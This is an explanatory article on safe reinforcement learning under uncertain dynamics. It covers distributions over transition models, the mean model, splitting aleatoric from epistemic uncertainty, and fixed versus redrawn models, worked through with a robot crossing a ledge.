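# Uncertain system dynamics in safe reinforcement learning

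## What does it mean to treat a system's dynamics as a distribution?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program that controls a robot or another system, learns how to act by trying actions and observing the results. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on the harm the agent may do. For example, a walking robot should not fall over, and a drone should not hit anyone. Whether the agent's actions stay within these limits depends on the system's dynamics, meaning how the system responds to each action. The dynamics are rarely known exactly, because engineers measure friction with some error, simulators leave things out, and the floor at a customer's site differs from the one in the laboratory.

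Treating a system's dynamics as a distribution means keeping many candidate descriptions of the dynamics and stating how plausible each one is, rather than picking the single best one and hoping it is close enough. Each candidate is itself probabilistic, because the same action can have different outcomes on different tries, so the result is a distribution over distributions. The idea is older than modern reinforcement learning. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) traces it to control theory and to Feldbaum's 1961 work on "dual control".

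### The decision problem and its safety limit

A state describes the system at one moment, for example a robot's position and speed. An action is what the agent does next, and a policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. The transition model p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The states, actions and transition model, together with a reward for each step and a rule for the starting state, make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

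Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use an online shop as their running example. The state is what the shop knows about a customer, including the contents of the cart. The action is the next product suggestion, and the reward is the profit at checkout. The transition model gives the probabilities that the customer adds a product, keeps browsing or checks out. If the shop knows those probabilities, finding the best policy is a planning problem. More realistically, the shop has to learn them from its customers, which is harder.

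The constrained version adds a cost to each step, which measures harm separately from reward. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as a search for the policy that will

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ B.

Here r is the reward, c is the cost, E is the expected value over all possible outcomes, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. B is the safety budget, the largest expected total cost that the policy may incur. Some papers leave out γ and add up the costs over an episode, which is one run of the task with a fixed number of steps.

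An agent can also be trained to maximise its reward minus the cost multiplied by a penalty weight. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) tried this on a simulated humanoid robot that had to squat without dropping below a set height. With the right weight, it did about as well as their constrained method. But the right weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance. By contrast, a designer can state what a cost budget means before training starts.

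A policy's expected reward and expected cost both depend on the transition model p, so the same policy can be well within its cost budget under one model and far over it under another.

### Two layers of probability

The first layer is the transition model p. Even someone who knew p exactly could predict only the probabilities of possible next states, and this remaining randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty. The second layer is a distribution over models, μ, which assigns a plausibility to each candidate p. Uncertainty about which candidate is true is called epistemic uncertainty when more data could resolve it. To simulate one step, we first sample a model from μ and then sample the next state from that model.

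The same split works for systems with continuous states. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) models the next state as f(x, a) + w, where x is the current state, a is the action and w is random noise. The noise belongs to the first layer. f is unknown, and the candidates for it form the second layer.

A small example separates uncertainty about which model is correct from the randomness within each model. A robot has to cross a ledge 100 times. If it falls, someone puts it back and it continues with the next crossing, so it may fall more than once. Under the first of two candidate models, the robot falls with probability 0.001 on each crossing. Under the second, the probability is 0.091. The distribution μ gives the first model a plausibility of 0.9 and the second 0.1. Each fall has a cost of 1, so the total cost is the number of falls.

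A more cautious designer might drop the plausibilities, keep only the set of candidates, and require a policy that still works under the worst of them. Derman, Mann and colleagues (2018) argue in *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* that this can be too cautious. In their example, an agent that wants to make money can either found a startup, which may make a fortune or go bankrupt, or live on a teacher's salary. An agent that plans for the worst case will choose teaching, however unlikely bankruptcy is. If the agent also has the plausibilities, it can take the odds of bankruptcy into account. But someone has to supply those plausibilities, and a bad outcome that is given too little weight will hardly affect the policy.

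### The mean model and what it leaves out

The obvious way to simplify two layers is to average them into one. Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, give the formula for a finite list of candidates. For every state, action and next state, multiply each model's probability by that model's plausibility and add up the results:

p̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ μ(p) · p(s′ | s, a), summed over all candidates p.

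The result, p̄, is the mean model, an ordinary transition model that any standard algorithm can use. For the ledge, it gives a fall probability of 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.01 per crossing. This is ten times the probability under the first candidate and about a ninth of the probability under the second, and μ assigns no probability to 0.01 being the true value.

Averaging over the candidates gives the correct probability for a single event, so anyone who accepts μ should put the chance of a fall on the next crossing at exactly 0.01. But the average loses information needed to answer questions about more than one step or about the candidates themselves.

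The first thing lost when a distribution is reduced to its mean model is how confident the agent is in its estimates. In the simplest learning scheme that Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe, the agent counts how often each next state has followed each state and action, and the mean model's probability for a next state is its count divided by the total. One fall in 100 crossings gives a probability of 0.01. So do 100 falls in 10,000 crossings, which are far stronger evidence, and so does the pair of candidates for the ledge.

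The mean model also stays the same regardless of the agent's experience. Su and Petrik assume that one unknown model holds throughout. A fall on the first crossing is then evidence for the second candidate, under which falls are much more likely, but the mean model keeps the fall probability at 0.01. Su and Petrik point out that even being in a particular state is informative, because the agent is more likely to reach that state under some models than others.

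Su and Petrik also measured how much reward is lost through this omission and found that it depends on the problem. They compared the policy that is best for the mean model with a policy from their own algorithm, which keeps the candidate models separate and reweights them by state and time. On a pest-control problem with 1,000 candidate models for training, the mean model's policy scored −704 on average and theirs scored −361. On a smaller version with 100 candidates, the scores were −2,147 and −1,067. The two policies tied on an inventory problem and an HIV-treatment problem. Both methods aimed for the best average reward across the candidates, so the gap on pest control does not come from extra caution about bad models.

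Averaging the candidate distributions into one rules out some goals. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2025) gives the example of a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5 per cent but does not know the true income distribution. If the policymaker blends the candidate distributions, the only available target is the poorest 5 per cent of the blend. If the policymaker keeps them separate, they can calculate the average income of the poorest 5 per cent under each candidate and focus on the half of the candidates where it is lowest. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of uncertainty could be combined, but argue that separating them makes the goal easier to interpret and, in this example, fairer.

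### Where the plausibilities come from

The symbol μ looks the same in every paper, but it can stand for quite different things.

In Bayesian work, the distribution is a posterior. The designer starts with a prior distribution over models, and the agent revises it as data arrive. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) uses a Dirichlet distribution, the standard choice for unknown probabilities over a finite list of outcomes, and updates it by counting observed transitions. Vignola and colleagues do the equivalent for continuous motion, then draw sample models from the result. The posterior normally narrows as data accumulate. Su and Petrik note that where data are missing, the weights on the models may come from expert judgement, or the designer may make them equal.

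A second source is a range of simulator settings. Before training, the designer decides how far friction, mass or delay may vary, and the simulator draws new values from that range. Roboticists call this domain randomisation. For their humanoid, Mestres and colleagues varied contact friction, pushes on the body, and errors in the estimated centre of mass and joint positions. For a small drone, they varied thrust, drag and the delay between command and response. The ranges need not be based on data. They are the designer's guess about how the simulator might be wrong, and running the simulator for longer does not correct a bad guess.

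Queeney and Benosman instead use μ to describe how the environment at deployment might differ from the single training environment in which their agent collects data. They treat this uncertainty as irreducible, since no amount of training data can reveal future disturbances. They also hold that domain randomisation works well in practice but does not guarantee robustness, because it optimises average performance over the chosen range.

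The plausibility of 0.9 in the ledge example could therefore be a degree of belief about one particular ledge, or the share of good ledges among all those the robot will be sent to. The mean model is calculated the same way in both cases, but a safety claim based on it means something different to the robot's owner in each.

### Three ways to require safety

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven ways of writing a safety constraint. Most are variants of three requirements: keep the expected cost within a budget, keep the probability of a bad event below a limit, or rule the bad event out.

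The expected-cost budget is among the most popular constraints, partly because cost then has the same mathematical form as reward and the same tools apply, but it limits only the average cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, although one episode in ten incurs four times the budget.

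Tetteh and Fleming then tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. These figures need careful interpretation because most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average. Only one algorithm on one task clearly met the budget on average but exceeded it in the worst episodes. Its mean cost was 19 and its worst-tenth average was 139, but the policy barely accomplished the task.

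A chance constraint, in the usual form given in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), requires the probability of reaching an unsafe state at any point within the time horizon to be at most δ. It does not account for how severe a failure is, so a trajectory with one step in the unsafe region counts the same as a trajectory with fifty.

If every unsafe step has a cost of 1, a budget of δ on the expected total cost of an episode guarantees the chance constraint that the probability of any unsafe step is at most δ. This is because an episode with any unsafe steps has a total cost of at least 1, so the probability of such an episode can't exceed the expected total. However, a policy can satisfy the chance constraint without meeting the budget. For example, a policy that goes wrong in one episode out of 100, and then stays in the unsafe region for 50 steps, satisfies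 a chance constraint of 0.01, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5. Wachi and colleagues therefore call the budget a conservative approximation, and note that most work avoids tackling the chance constraint directly. Mestres and colleagues also used the budget in their robot experiments. Using the chance constraint directly tended to stall learning, possibly because it gives the agent so little feedback.

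The strictest requirement is that the agent never enters a forbidden state or, in a milder form, that total damage never exceeds a fixed limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares the milder form with an expected-damage budget in a toy problem, where each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage. With a hard limit of 5, the best policy moves left five times and then goes right in every episode. With an expected-damage budget of 5, the best policy moves left with probability 5/6 at each step. Average reward and average damage are the same as under the hard limit, but about one episode in six ends with ten or more units of damage. However, Wachi and colleagues observe that hard limits usually reduce the reward. On the ledge, a fall has positive probability under both candidate models, so the robot can be certain of never falling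 only if it doesn't cross.

Each of these requirements depends on a transition model, and there are two candidate models for the ledge. Suppose the robot's owner will accept a 2 per cent chance of a fall on a single crossing. The policy meets this limit under the first candidate, where the chance of a fall is 0.1 per cent, but not under the second, where it is 9.1 per cent. It also meets the limit under the mean model, where the chance is 1 per cent. The owner has to decide whether to judge the policy by the average, by the worst candidate, or by a risk operator, a function that reduces the whole spread of results to one number and usually gives the bad ones extra weight.

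## Which uncertainty is chance and which is ignorance, and can they be separated?

A robot that falls off a ledge may have had bad luck on a good ledge, or the ledge may be bad. More crossings will show which, and if the ledge is bad, the owner can pick another route. But if the ledge is good, no amount of data will remove the 1-in-1,000 chance of a fall.

That remaining chance is aleatoric uncertainty (roughly, "relating to chance"), the spread of possible next states under a single transition model. Epistemic uncertainty (roughly, "relating to knowledge") is not knowing which ledge it is, the spread of μ over the models. A prediction from the mean model mixes the two, and researchers commonly use one of two formulas to separate them.

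### Splitting entropy and variance

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

The total uncertainty about the next state is the entropy of the mean model's prediction, H[p̄(· | s, a)]. Now suppose that someone reveals the true model p. The uncertainty that remains is H[p(· | s, a)]. The robot does not know in advance which model this will be, so it averages the remaining entropy over μ. That average is the aleatoric part, and the epistemic part is whatever is left:

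H[p̄(· | s, a)] − E_μ[ H[p(· | s, a)] ] = I(s′; p).

I(s′; p) is the mutual information between the next state and the model. It measures how much knowing the model would help to predict the next state, and also how much the robot would learn about the model, on average, from seeing the next state. It is zero when all the plausible models make the same prediction.

The other formula uses variance and applies to any numerical outcome Y, such as a position or a cost. Under one model, E[Y² | p] = Var(Y | p) + (E[Y | p])². Averaging both sides over μ and subtracting (E[Y])² gives the law of total variance:

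Var(Y) = E_μ[ Var(Y | p) ] + Var_μ( E[Y | p] ).

The average variance within the models is aleatoric. The variance between the models' mean predictions is epistemic.

For one crossing of the ledge, let Y be 1 if the robot falls and 0 if it does not. An outcome of this kind with probability q has variance q(1 − q), so the total variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The aleatoric part is 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.091 × 0.909 = 0.009171. The epistemic part is 0.9 × (0.001 − 0.01)² + 0.1 × (0.091 − 0.01)² = 0.000729. The same crossing looks rather different in bits:

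| | Variance | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.0099 | 0.081 |
| Aleatoric | 0.009171 | 0.054 |
| Epistemic | 0.000729 | 0.027 |
| Epistemic share | 7% | 33% |

So there is no single answer to how much of the uncertainty is ignorance, even when the candidates and their plausibilities are known exactly. Nor does a small share mean that the ignorance is harmless. One candidate makes a fall 91 times as likely as the other, yet this accounts for only 7 per cent of the variance on one crossing. (Over many crossings the share grows, if the same model holds throughout.)

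The aleatoric figure, 0.009171, is also an average over good and bad ledges. The variance due to chance is 0.000999 on a good ledge and 0.082719 on a bad one, so a robot that doesn't know which kind of ledge it is on can't know how large that variance is.

### When the model varies from place to place

If 0.9 is the share of ledges that are good, rather than a belief about one ledge, the result is still 0.000729, but "epistemic" no longer describes the uncertainty well. Studying more ledges would improve the estimate of the share, but the ledges would still differ as much as before.

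Queeney and Benosman study this kind of variation, which they treat as irreducible. They call it model uncertainty to distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which an agent can reduce by collecting data during training. Their method takes an ordinary average over chance outcomes within each model and applies caution only to the differences between models.

But whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on when the agent stops learning. A robot that keeps updating its beliefs after it arrives can find out which kind of ledge it is on, while one whose policy was final before it left the factory cannot. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a similar view from engineering. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argued in 2009 that modellers use the labels "chance" and "ignorance" only to mark which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

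### A separate penalty for each kind of risk

If the two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses, an agent could treat them differently when choosing a policy. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, tried this on two simulated industrial systems.

The dynamics model is a neural network that predicts the next state as f(s, a, z; W) + ε, where W is the network's weights, z is a latent variable (an unobserved random input), and ε is noise added to the network's output. Because z passes through the network, it can produce complicated randomness, such as a system that jumps to one of two very different states. With the weights fixed, the network is a single transition model, and its aleatoric uncertainty comes from z and ε. The distribution over models, μ, is a distribution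 over the weights.

The agent had only a batch of recorded data from an existing controller and could not collect more. It searched for the policy that minimises

E[C] + Σₜ √( λₑ² Var_μ(E[cₜ | W]) + λₐ² E_μ[Var(cₜ | W)] ).

C is the total cost and cₜ is the cost at step t. The coefficients λₑ and λₐ set the penalties on epistemic and aleatoric risk, respectively. To estimate both risks, the method samples M sets of network weights and simulates N episodes with each set. The variance between the M average costs gives the epistemic risk. The variance in cost across each set's N episodes, averaged over the M sets, gives the aleatoric risk.

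If N is too small, chance will look like disagreement between models. On the ledge, the average of N crossings under one model has a chance variance of about 0.009171/N. With N = 10, this is roughly 0.0009, more than the whole epistemic variance of 0.000729.

Penalising the epistemic part makes sense when no new data will arrive. If the true weights are a draw from μ, the epistemic variance equals the expected squared gap between the average cost the model predicts and the true average cost. Depeweg and colleagues call this gap model bias. The penalty keeps the policy in regions where the model's predictions should be accurate, provided that μ is sound.

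On the first system, a public simulator called the industrial benchmark, the policy with no risk penalty had high cost and high model bias. Its real performance diverged from the prediction after about 20 steps. Raising the epistemic penalty reduced the bias but gradually increased the average cost. Penalising epistemic risk alone gave the best trade-off between cost and bias, and adding a noise penalty worsened it. On a wind-turbine simulator, the best trade-offs came from policies with a substantial noise penalty (λₐ = 7.5). Depeweg and colleagues attribute this to turbulence, which strongly affects costs in the noisy regions.

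These results show that a single penalty on the total can be the wrong choice, and that the right pair of weights depends on the task. They don't show that the policies met a safety limit, because the comparison was between average cost and model bias. *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper by the same group, penalised only epistemic risk. It called a policy safe if its average performance stayed close to the model's prediction, so a predictably dangerous policy could still pass.

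When the agent can collect more data, there is a case for rewarding epistemic uncertainty (ignorance) instead of penalizing it. *Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that adds a bonus for epistemic uncertainty and a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty (chance). The planner uses an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task, each of which predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The predicted variances measure aleatoric uncertainty, and how much the networks' predictions differ measures epistemic uncertainty.

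One experiment tested an epistemic bonus in a toy maze where an agent must cross one of three bridges over lava. The middle bridge is the shortest, but random gusts can blow the agent off. A standard planner that considered only expected cost found one route and stopped exploring. The epistemic bonus sent the agent to places where it had little data. A bonus for total uncertainty would have kept sending it back to the middle bridge, because the wind there stays unpredictable however often the agent visits.

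Vlastelica and colleagues then gave both planners the same well-trained model. Over 50 runs, the standard planner reached the goal 58 per cent of the time, because it sometimes risked crossing the windy bridge. The noise penalty raised the success rate to as much as 96 per cent, but a larger penalty made the agent so cautious that it moved only slowly. The gain came from penalising noise after exploration had covered the maze, so it is little evidence of how safe the exploration itself was.

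The two approaches conflict less than they seem to. Depeweg and colleagues' agent avoided unfamiliar regions because it had no way to reduce its ignorance, while Vlastelica and colleagues' agent could learn about those regions by visiting them. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) combines both approaches in one objective, which rewards epistemic uncertainty during exploration and penalizes it when the agent learns from a fixed dataset.

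### Can a learned model tell them apart?

The ledge example separates chance from ignorance exactly, because it specifies the candidate dynamics and how plausible each one is. A neural network has to infer both kinds of uncertainty from the same recorded transitions, and a surprising result may be noise or a sign that the model is wrong.

For networks with latent variables, separating the two kinds of uncertainty is a mathematical problem as well as a practical one. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) shows this with a one-unit network whose output depends on W(x + z), where W is the only weight, x is the input and z is the latent noise. Dividing the weight by a number C and replacing the noise with (C − 1)x + Cz leaves the product unchanged, so the new version fits the data equally well. But the "noise"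 now contains information about the input and the weight is wrong, so the network predicts poorly on new data, where the noise is random again.

More data do not solve this. Every data point has its own noise variable, and the prior makes small values more probable for all of them. When the inputs are large enough relative to the noise, a value of C slightly below 1 makes the noise values smaller on average. With enough data, this advantage outweighs the prior on the weight, even if that prior makes the true weight more probable. Yacoby and colleagues prove that the wrong version becomes more probable than the truth, with a probability that approaches 1 as the dataset grows. On three synthetic datasets, the most probable solution generalised poorly and overestimated the aleatoric uncertainty.

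To fix this, they force the inferred noise to be independent of the inputs and to match its assumed distribution. This improved results on synthetic and real data but left another problem unsolved. On one dataset with two-branched noise, the usual training objective favoured models that fit badly, even when training started from the truth. Depeweg and colleagues had used a different objective, and on toy problems its split between chance and ignorance resembled the one from a method that is much more exact but needs much more computation. The 2019 result therefore does not by itself overturn their experiments, but it does mean that a good fit to the data is no evidence that the split is right.

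The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate in image classifiers. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) applied the entropy split to twelve methods for classifying images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, and ranked the images by each kind of uncertainty. The correlations between the two rankings were between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order, so the "aleatoric" and "epistemic" scores were largely measuring the same thing.

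Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are also rarer in the dataset, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They got a correlation of only 0.15 by pairing an ordinary classifier's uncertainty with an unrelated measure of how far an image lies from the training data. That distance measure was also the best at spotting corrupted images, but it had been trained on the same level of corruption, and its advantage disappeared when the level changed.

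de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that correlated scores prove nothing on their own. If hard images really are both noisier and less familiar, accurate scores will correlate. They propose changing one kind of uncertainty at a time and checking whether the other estimate stays put. When they trained image classifiers on between 1 and 100 per cent of the data, the aleatoric estimate usually rose with the amount of data, although the noise had not changed. When they scrambled labels to add noise, the entropy split kept its epistemic estimate fairly steady. An ensemble trained on ImageNet passed the test for epistemic uncertainty but failed it for aleatoric uncertainty.

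If dynamics models behave the same way, an agent that penalises only noise would be least cautious when it has the least data. But these experiments used classifiers, so the effect may differ in size on a robot.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They took the inputs from 13 real datasets but generated the outputs from random functions with known noise, so they could calculate the correct uncertainties and compare each method's estimates with them. Across 312 tasks, the rank correlations between the 17 methods' estimates and the correct values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty.

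This benchmark partly restores the case for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. When Wizgall and colleagues measured epistemic uncertainty as the variance between plausible functions, the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties had a rank correlation of 0.42. The correlation between a plain ensemble's two estimates was 0.07 below that value, while the worst method's was 0.58 above it. Wizgall and colleagues, who include Mucsányi, conclude that excess entanglement under this definition is less severe than the 2024 study suggested. They also found that low entanglement did not guarantee accurate estimates.

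They prefer a broader definition of epistemic uncertainty, which also counts the gap between the model's prediction and the best prediction the data would allow. Every method tracked this broader quantity less well than it tracked the variance. An ensemble shows why. If all its networks make the same mistake, their predictions match and the estimated uncertainty is low. For safety, this is a more serious problem than entanglement, because the error appears in neither the aleatoric nor the epistemic estimate.

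The benchmark covers only single predictions of numerical outputs, whereas an agent has to predict many steps ahead. *Biased Dreams* (2026) addresses part of this gap by studying models that learn dynamics from images and predict in a compressed internal representation. Methods that use such models for safety or exploration assume that uncertainty in this representation reflects how reliable long predictions are, and the paper questions that assumption.

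### Are two labels enough?

A more basic objection is that the estimators disagree because researchers have not agreed on what they are estimating. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the field uses the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many ideas. "Aleatoric" may refer to the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, the average entropy in the formula above, or the uncertainty that would remain after infinite data, and these can all differ.

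The ledge example shows how the last two differ. The formula gives 0.054 bits of aleatoric uncertainty. After infinitely many crossings, the robot would have 0.011 bits of uncertainty left if the ledge is good, or 0.440 if it is bad. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore treat the formula's output as an estimate of the irreducible part, and show that it can be very inaccurate when data are scarce.

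They would instead start from the decision and define uncertainty as the loss that an agent expects even if it takes the best action its beliefs allow. This is the variance if the loss is the squared error of a numerical prediction, and the entropy if it is the loss usually used to score probability forecasts. The ledge therefore has two different epistemic shares because each belongs to a different task. The reducible part is how much the expected loss would fall with more data, which depends on how the agent collects the data. A robot that never goes near the ledge can gather data for years without learning which candidate is true.

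Kirchhof and colleagues show that definitions of epistemic uncertainty can give very different results for the same beliefs. Suppose a learner has ruled out all but two models, one in which an event is certain and one in which it is impossible. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement between the remaining models, but close to zero if defined by how many models remain. Another definition uses the distance from the training data, which the learner's beliefs alone don't determine.

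They also point to errors from a model that is too simple. If someone fits a straight line to curved data, the leftover error will not shrink with more data, so some researchers call it aleatoric. Others call it epistemic because a better model would remove it. The same dispute arises for a robot whose model has no variable for wind. Gusts look like pure chance without a wind sensor, and an engineer who classifies them as chance may never think to add one.

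Kirchhof and colleagues write mainly about chatbots, which can ask users for missing information. They accept that the two terms are still useful during training, especially for choosing which data to collect, as long as researchers define them.

### Which decisions need the split?

Separating chance from ignorance is most clearly needed when choosing what data to collect. Depeweg and colleagues compared agents that picked new data points by epistemic uncertainty (ignorance) with agents that used total uncertainty. In a simulation with complicated, uneven noise, the epistemic rule produced a better model after 150 rounds, with a test score of 1.18 compared with 0.57 for total uncertainty. On a simpler problem the scores were almost equal, −2.04 and −2.06, because the two measures rose and fell together.

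A rough estimate of ignorance is often enough for choosing an agent's next experiment. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that mutual information was a poor estimate of how much uncertainty would disappear in the long run, but a better estimate of how much the model would learn from its next observation, which is what matters for this choice. If the estimate is wrong, the agent mostly wastes time, provided that something else keeps it safe.

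Deciding when to trust the model also depends on separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that practises in its learned model only where the epistemic part of the entropy is below a threshold. A noisy region can still be suitable for practice if the model captures the noise correctly. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, makes a similar distinction for agents already in operation. Epistemic uncertainty may be a reason to gather information or restrict what the system does, whereas aleatoric uncertainty may call for robust control even after more data arrive. A bad estimate is more dangerous during operation, because an agent that wrongly trusts its model will not detect that it should stop.

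Limiting the overall probability of harm does not require separating chance from ignorance, because the harm is the same whichever one causes it. Vlastelica and colleagues separate the two in their bonus and penalty, but their safety constraint uses the total predicted probability of a violation. *CAPSULE* (2026) also combines both kinds of uncertainty in its safety barrier. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) covers both by applying one risk operator to the agent's total return.

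The total uncertainty must come from a consistent calculation, however. *A unified uncertainty-aware exploration* (Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis, 2024) reports that simply adding separate estimates of chance and ignorance makes exploring agents take excessive risks. The law of total variance justifies adding the two parts when both come from the same μ, but not when they come from unrelated estimators.

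The ledge's owner may refuse to send a robot onto a bad ledge even if the average chance of a fall is acceptable. A limit on the total isn't enough to enforce this, so the designer has to keep the candidate models separate. That is straightforward when the designer has listed the models, but much less certain when a neural network has to supply them. If the network misclassifies some ignorance as noise, a margin based on the total may still be wide enough, but a rule that protects only against bad models will be too lax.

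## Does it matter whether the unknown model stays fixed or changes at every step?

A designer can predict one step from a list of candidate models and their plausibilities, but to predict several, the designer must also decide whether the same model applies to all of them. Suppose the robot makes 100 crossings. If it uses the same ledge every time, the model is fixed, because the ledge stays good or bad throughout. If it uses 100 different ledges, each with a 10 per cent chance of being bad, the model is redrawn at every crossing.

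In *RASR*, Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) call uncertainty static when the unknown model stays fixed and dynamic when it is redrawn at every step. They study the dynamic kind because it is easier to optimise, and hope to build on it to handle the static kind later. Both give the same prediction for the next step but quite different safety figures for a whole task.

### One hundred crossings

Before the robot sets out, its chance of falling on any particular crossing is 1 per cent under both assumptions. If the model is redrawn, the crossings are independent, so the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the model is fixed, we work out the chance for each kind of ledge and then average, which gives 1 − (0.9 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ + 0.1 × 0.909¹⁰⁰), or about 19 per cent.

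| Over 100 crossings | Fixed model | Redrawn model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of falls | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one fall | 19% | 63% |
| Chance of five or more falls | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| Variance of the number of falls | 8.21 | 0.99 |

Neither assumption is always more cautious. An owner who will accept a 20 per cent chance of at least one fall can approve the job on a single ledge but not on 100 different ones. But if the robot can survive four falls and breaks on the fifth, it is about 28 times as likely to break on a single ledge as on 100 different ones. This is because the robot usually doesn't fall on a good ledge but falls about nine times on a bad one.

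The expected number of falls is the same in both columns only because a fall does not affect what happens next. If the first fall ended the job, the robot would attempt an average of 87 crossings on a single ledge and 63 on a series of different ones. In most tasks, therefore, the assumption can also change the expected cost, and a policy may meet its safety budget under one assumption but not the other.

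Redrawing the model at every step simplifies the calculation, because the probability of any sequence of states is then the product of the mean model's one-step probabilities. The two layers reduce to the mean model, and Hau and colleagues prove that this also holds for one risk operator, the entropic risk measure. The reduction fails when the model is fixed, as the difference between 19 and 63 per cent shows. A program that simulates the robot must draw a model once per episode if the model is assumed fixed, and once per step if it is assumed to change.

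### Why ignorance adds up faster than chance

Let q be the unknown probability of a fall on each crossing, and N the number of falls in T crossings. If q is fixed, the expected number of falls for a given q is Tq, and the variance around that number is Tq(1 − q). The law of total variance then gives

Var(N) = T · E_μ[q(1 − q)] + T² · Var_μ(q).

The aleatoric part grows in proportion to T. The epistemic part is the variance of Tq, so it grows in proportion to T². For 100 crossings, the aleatoric part is 100 × 0.009171 = 0.92 and the epistemic part is 10,000 × 0.000729 = 7.29. The epistemic part is therefore 89 per cent of the total variance, compared with 7 per cent for a single crossing. It exceeds the aleatoric part from the thirteenth crossing onward.

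The reason is that luck partly cancels out across crossings, whereas an error about q is the same on every crossing. If the model is redrawn, each crossing has its own q, and these differences partly cancel out as well. Both parts then grow in proportion to T, and the epistemic share stays at 7 per cent. In a task with many states, the growth may not follow these exact powers, but a shared error still accumulates without the cancellation that reduces independent errors. A designer who examines uncertainty one step at a time can therefore dismiss an error that accounts for most of the risk over the whole job.

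### Learning during the job

If the model is fixed, every crossing is also evidence about the ledge. To update its belief, the robot multiplies each model's plausibility by the probability of what just happened under that model, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The bad model's plausibility drops from 0.1 to about 0.01 after 25 safe crossings, about 0.001 after 50, and about 9 in a million after 100. A fall is much stronger evidence, and one on the first crossing raises the bad model's plausibility from 0.1 to 0.91.

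The robot can act on this evidence, for example by giving up after its first fall. On a single ledge of unknown quality, it would then average 0.19 falls in 87 attempted crossings, or one fall per 467 crossings, compared with one per 100 if it always carried on. On a series of different ledges, the same rule gives 0.63 falls in 63 crossings, which is still one per 100. Giving up then reduces falls only because the robot makes fewer crossings, since a fall on one ledge is no evidence about the next.

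A robot that wrongly assumes a fixed model will become overconfident. After 100 safe crossings of 100 different ledges, it would put the risk of the next crossing at 0.1 per cent, when the true risk is still 1 per cent.

### Planning with beliefs

Giving up after the first fall is a sensible rule, but it may not be the best one. A planner can find the best rule by treating the agent's belief as part of the state, which gives a Bayes-adaptive decision process. Its state is a pair (s, b), where s is the ordinary state and b is the current distribution over models, which starts as μ. After action a, the probability of each next state s′ comes from the mean model, calculated with b instead of μ. The belief then changes to b′, where b′(p) is proportional to b(p) · p(s′ | s, a). The pair (s′, b′) contains everything from the past that matters, so this is an ordinary Markov decision process with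 a known transition model, even though the real system's dynamics are unknown.

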